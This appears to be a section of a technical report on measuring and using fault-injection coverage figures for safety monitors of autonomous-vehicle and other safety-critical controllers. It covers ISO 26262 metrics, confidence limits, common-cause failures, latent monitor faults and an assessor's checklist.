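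The least demanding use of a coverage figure is as evidence that the fault handling works at all. The team has to trigger every safety mechanism in the final build, but it can choose the faults by hand because nobody will use the percentage in a calculation. The team also needs a good definition of failure. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, corrupted the messages inside robots and vehicles and checked safety rules such as speed limits. In one unmanned ground vehicle, only these checks revealed 22 of the 27 bugs, so a test that looked only for software crashes would have missed those 22.

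In a safety case, a single failure can matter more than the pass rate. The testers told the developers of another robot that its arm could hit its body. The developers did not fix the bug, and a later collision damaged the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair.

### ISO 26262 asks for a number

ISO 26262 is the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that the standard rates each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well people can control it. The most dangerous hazards get level D and the mildest get level A.

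The standard defines diagnostic coverage as the share of a hardware part's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control, so frequent faults count for more than rare ones. The 2018 edition treats 60% as low coverage, 90% as medium and 99% as high. For the hardware as a whole, it also suggests targets for the share of the failure rate that comes from faults that are harmless or that a safety mechanism covers. These are at least 99% for a level D hazard, 97% for level C and 90% for level B.

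Harmless faults raise this figure. If 80% of a computer's faults are harmless and its monitors catch 95% of the rest, the figure is 99% (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.99). An engineer who used 99% as the monitors' coverage in the accident-rate formula would predict a fifth of the true number of accidents, because the monitors miss 5% of the harmful faults, not 1%.

ISO 26262 also recommends fault injection tests to check that safety mechanisms work. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) states that diagnostic coverage often decides whether a design complies, and lists injection campaigns and recertification after software updates among the main costs.

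A third edition is in preparation, but the 2018 edition is still current. The 12-week ballot on the draft of the new edition's hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), opened on 14 October 2026. The draft still includes the hardware metrics and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken.

That exclusion matters for learned controllers because a network can miss a pedestrian while its computer works perfectly, and the metric doesn't count that failure. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a light detector's loss of sensitivity under ISO 26262 and the scattering of light by airborne particles under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both standards.

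ISO 26262 covers software bugs, but *SISSA* (2024) notes that the standard describes such systematic failures as hard to express as probabilities. The standard's numerical targets therefore apply to random hardware failures, so a car could meet them even if its monitor misses most of the network's ordinary mistakes.

### Standards that ask for an argument

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers construct the safety argument and define the requirements before they turn to data and training. ISO's final draft has a section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative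 arguments, so a coverage figure can support the safety case without being enough to prove it.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes presenting a runtime monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and using its log of violations for the continuous monitoring that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. A team that does this should report two coverage figures, one for hardware faults and one for the network's ordinary mistakes.

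UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its latest edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument. Zizyte and colleagues report that the first edition required both fault injection and runtime monitoring but did not require teams to use them together. They recommend combining them because a monitor can show, with little extra effort, whether the safety goals still hold while a fault is present.

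Aviation rules for machine learning are still in draft. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third version of its guidance in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's industry working group, *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for ED-324, a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In a summary for other regulators, EASA suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions and how it connects to the safety assessment, but the summary contains no coverage percentage.

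*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that EASA's guidance calls for numerical bounds on how well the model itself performs on new data, and that EASA is exploring runtime monitors as one way to show compliance. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in items at the two highest assurance levels. Any change to the computer that runs the model requires an impact analysis, and earlier approval does not carry over automatically. The US regulator, the FAA, agrees on the evidence project by project. One early case was a small network that only suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot.

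### Coverage in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear risk analysts calculate how combinations of failures could lead to an accident, and the NRC methodology is meant to supply the coverage values for such models. Lee, Kim and Jung (2014), in *Experimental Approach to Evaluate the Reliability of Digital I&C Systems*, use this formula for a digital protection system:

failure probability = (hardware failure probability + software failure probability) × (1 − coverage)

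If the two probabilities add up to 1 in 100,000, a coverage of 90% gives 1 in a million and a coverage of 99% gives 1 in 10 million.

The researchers measured coverage on a prototype of a Korean reactor protection system by forcing memory bits to 0 or 1. Of the 55,752 faults injected, 5,144 would have prevented a shutdown signal, and the system's checks missed 116 of those, which gives a coverage of 97.74%. For a random sample of that size, the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 97.4%, so sampling error has little effect on the figure.

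The choice of faults matters much more. Lee and colleagues tested 3% of the used memory, and only the first and last bits of each line of machine code. They expected a conservative estimate because errors in those bits usually have larger effects. But such errors may also be easier to detect, which would make the coverage figure too high. The formula also applies the same coverage to software failures, although a programming mistake can corrupt data quite differently from a stuck bit.

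Analysts have even less data on how often the systems fail. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) found 636 potential digital failures at US plants in an industry database for 1997 to 2023. The records do not consistently include operating hours or numbers of demands, so analysts cannot routinely turn the counts into rates. The cause is unknown for 433 of the 489 hardware-related failures, so it is also hard to work out each fault type's share for a weighted coverage estimate.

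### Calculating with the lower limit

Suppose a controller creates one demand per 1,000 hours, and its monitor prevented the accident in 999 of 1,000 randomly drawn test demands. The estimated mitigation coverage is 99.9%, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is 99.53%.

| Mitigation coverage | Accidents per million hours | Hours per accident |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% (estimate) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
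| 99.53% (lower limit) | 4.7 | 211,000 |
| 99% | 10 | 100,000 |

A drop in coverage from 99.9% to 99% means ten times as many accidents, and this campaign could not rule out a rate almost five times the estimate.

The rate of demands is uncertain too. Suppose it is estimated from 20 demands in 20,000 hours of driving. For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 97.5% confidence. The demand rate could then be as high as 1.54 per 1,000 hours and coverage as low as 99.44%, which gives 8.6 accidents per million hours. More evidence is needed to support a claim of at most one accident per million hours, even though the estimated demand rate and coverage meet that target exactly.

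### Causes that disable the controller and the monitor together

These calculations are too optimistic if the campaign left out causes that disable the controller and the monitor at once. One such cause is the failure of a shared computer. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) notes that moving a car's functions onto one central computer can shorten delays but creates a single point of failure. Putting the lidar brake on the driving network's computer might therefore speed up its response, but one crash could stop both. A shared power supply carries the same risk. If a shared sensor is faulty, both components keep running but may have the same wrong picture of the road.

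Shared training data can also lower coverage when the controller and the monitor are both neural networks. Suppose each fails on 100 of 10,000 scenes. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on about one scene, and coverage would be about 99%. If training on the same pictures made them both fail on the same 50 scenes, coverage would be 50%.

Shared assumptions can cause an accident even when every component works as designed. In the earlier braking example, the monitor had 0.8 seconds to raise an alarm about an obstacle 30 metres ahead, assuming the car could brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the monitor has 0.22 seconds. If the planner and the monitor both assume a dry road, the planner drives too fast and the monitor brakes too late.

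Let s be the share of demands whose cause also disables the monitor. Then:

overall coverage = (1 − s) × coverage for all other demands

The table shows accidents per million hours at one demand per 1,000 hours.

| Share of common causes | 99% monitor | 99.9% monitor | Perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 11 | 10 |

Improving the monitor from 99% to 99.9% prevents 90% of the remaining accidents if there are no common causes, but only 45% with 1% common causes, when even a perfect monitor leaves ten accidents. The team could also prevent 45% by keeping the 99% monitor and reducing common causes from 1% to 0.1%, perhaps with a separate power supply.

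To find common causes, engineers can inject faults into whatever the two components share, for instance by cutting the power, overloading the processor or freezing the sensor. If the campaign includes these faults as often as they occur in service, the measured coverage already accounts for them, so engineers should not subtract them again.

Listing every combination of failures soon becomes impractical. Lee and colleagues mention a reactor design with 16 processors that do the same job, so there are 65,519 combinations in which two or more fail together. Liu and colleagues distinguish between redundant parts that fail for the same reason, such as two copies of one program, and a single digital failure that affects several functions. They advise analysts to model the second case as an explicit dependency, because the usual common-cause parameters describe redundant hardware.

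### When the monitor itself is broken

Campaigns normally begin each run with a working monitor. In service, the monitor may have failed weeks before a demand occurs without anyone noticing, because it does not act until then. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) therefore separates the probability that a safety function fails on demand from its coverage, which is how well it detects hazards when it is working.

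Suppose a monitor develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds and removes them. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2 hours on average:

share of time out of action ≈ λ × T / 2

If the monitor develops one fault per 100,000 hours and is tested every 1,000 hours, it is out of action 0.5% of the time. If its coverage is otherwise 99.9%, this downtime raises the number of accidents from one to six per million hours.

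A self-test every ten hours would cut the 0.5% to 0.005% if it found every fault. If the test misses one fault in ten, and only a workshop inspection every 10,000 hours finds the missed faults, the monitor is again out of action about 0.5% of the time. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 suggests a separate target of 90% for such latent hardware faults at level D.

A self-test does not help when the monitor's design is wrong. Zizyte and colleagues describe a common mistake in which a program checks a vehicle's speed in two perpendicular directions separately. A drone that flies at the limit in both directions is moving 41% faster than the limit. They found speeding of this kind in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, during normal operation. Installing a second copy of the monitor adds no protection against such a mistake, because both copies have it.

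If common causes account for 1% of faults, the monitor is out of action 0.5% of the time, and coverage is otherwise 99.9%, overall coverage is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999, or 98.4%. That means 16 accidents per million hours instead of the one expected at 99.9% coverage.

### The dispute over a single number

Risk analysts want a coverage figure because if they leave it out of a model, they are still assuming something about the monitor, usually that it catches every fault or none. Lee and colleagues consider coverage very important for reliability, and engineers can measure it without waiting for real accidents.

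Critics object that a coverage figure depends too much on its setting, and they can cite Popov and Strigini's warning about changes in the mix of faults or inputs. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* leaves coverage out of its general formula because coverage is specific to each application.

Supporters can reply that other parameters in a risk model also depend on their setting. A pump's failure rate depends on what it pumps, and analysts handle this by stating the conditions, trying a range of values and measuring again after a change. Critics answer that engineers know what wears out a pump, but nobody has a complete list of what makes a learned controller fail, and a single round of retraining can change those causes.

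The supporters' argument is stronger for random hardware faults, because physical tests can show how often these occur and the software stays fixed between releases. The critics' argument is stronger for a learned controller's ordinary mistakes, for which a safety case should give a separate coverage figure for each type of demand and each version of the controller, and check the resulting accident rate against tests of the whole car.

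### Questions for an assessor

| Question | Sign that the team neglected it |
|---|---|
| What is the figure a percentage of? | "99% coverage" with no denominator, or with harmless faults counted as successes |
| Did the team test the software that will be deployed? | No record of the exact binary and model weights, or weights newer than the campaign |
| Does the mix of faults match service? | Equal numbers of faults from each class, combined in a plain average |
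| Does the campaign include the network's ordinary mistakes? | A fault list with only bit flips and broken sensors |
| Did alarms come early enough? | Alarms counted until the end of the run, with no deadline based on stopping distance |
| What happened in runs with no visible effect? | All of them called safe, with no longer runs to check |
| Could the injector have caused the alarms? | No runs with a null fault |
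| How often does the monitor raise false alarms? | No rate, or a rate measured at a different threshold |
| Does the risk model use a confidence limit? | A coverage of exactly 100%, or an accident rate with no range |
| What could disable the controller and the monitor together? | Faults injected only into the controller, and a system diagram without power supplies or processors |
| How would anyone know that the monitor had failed? | No test interval, and no allowance for time out of action |
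| Which changes require a new measurement? | The same coverage figure in the safety cases for several model versions |
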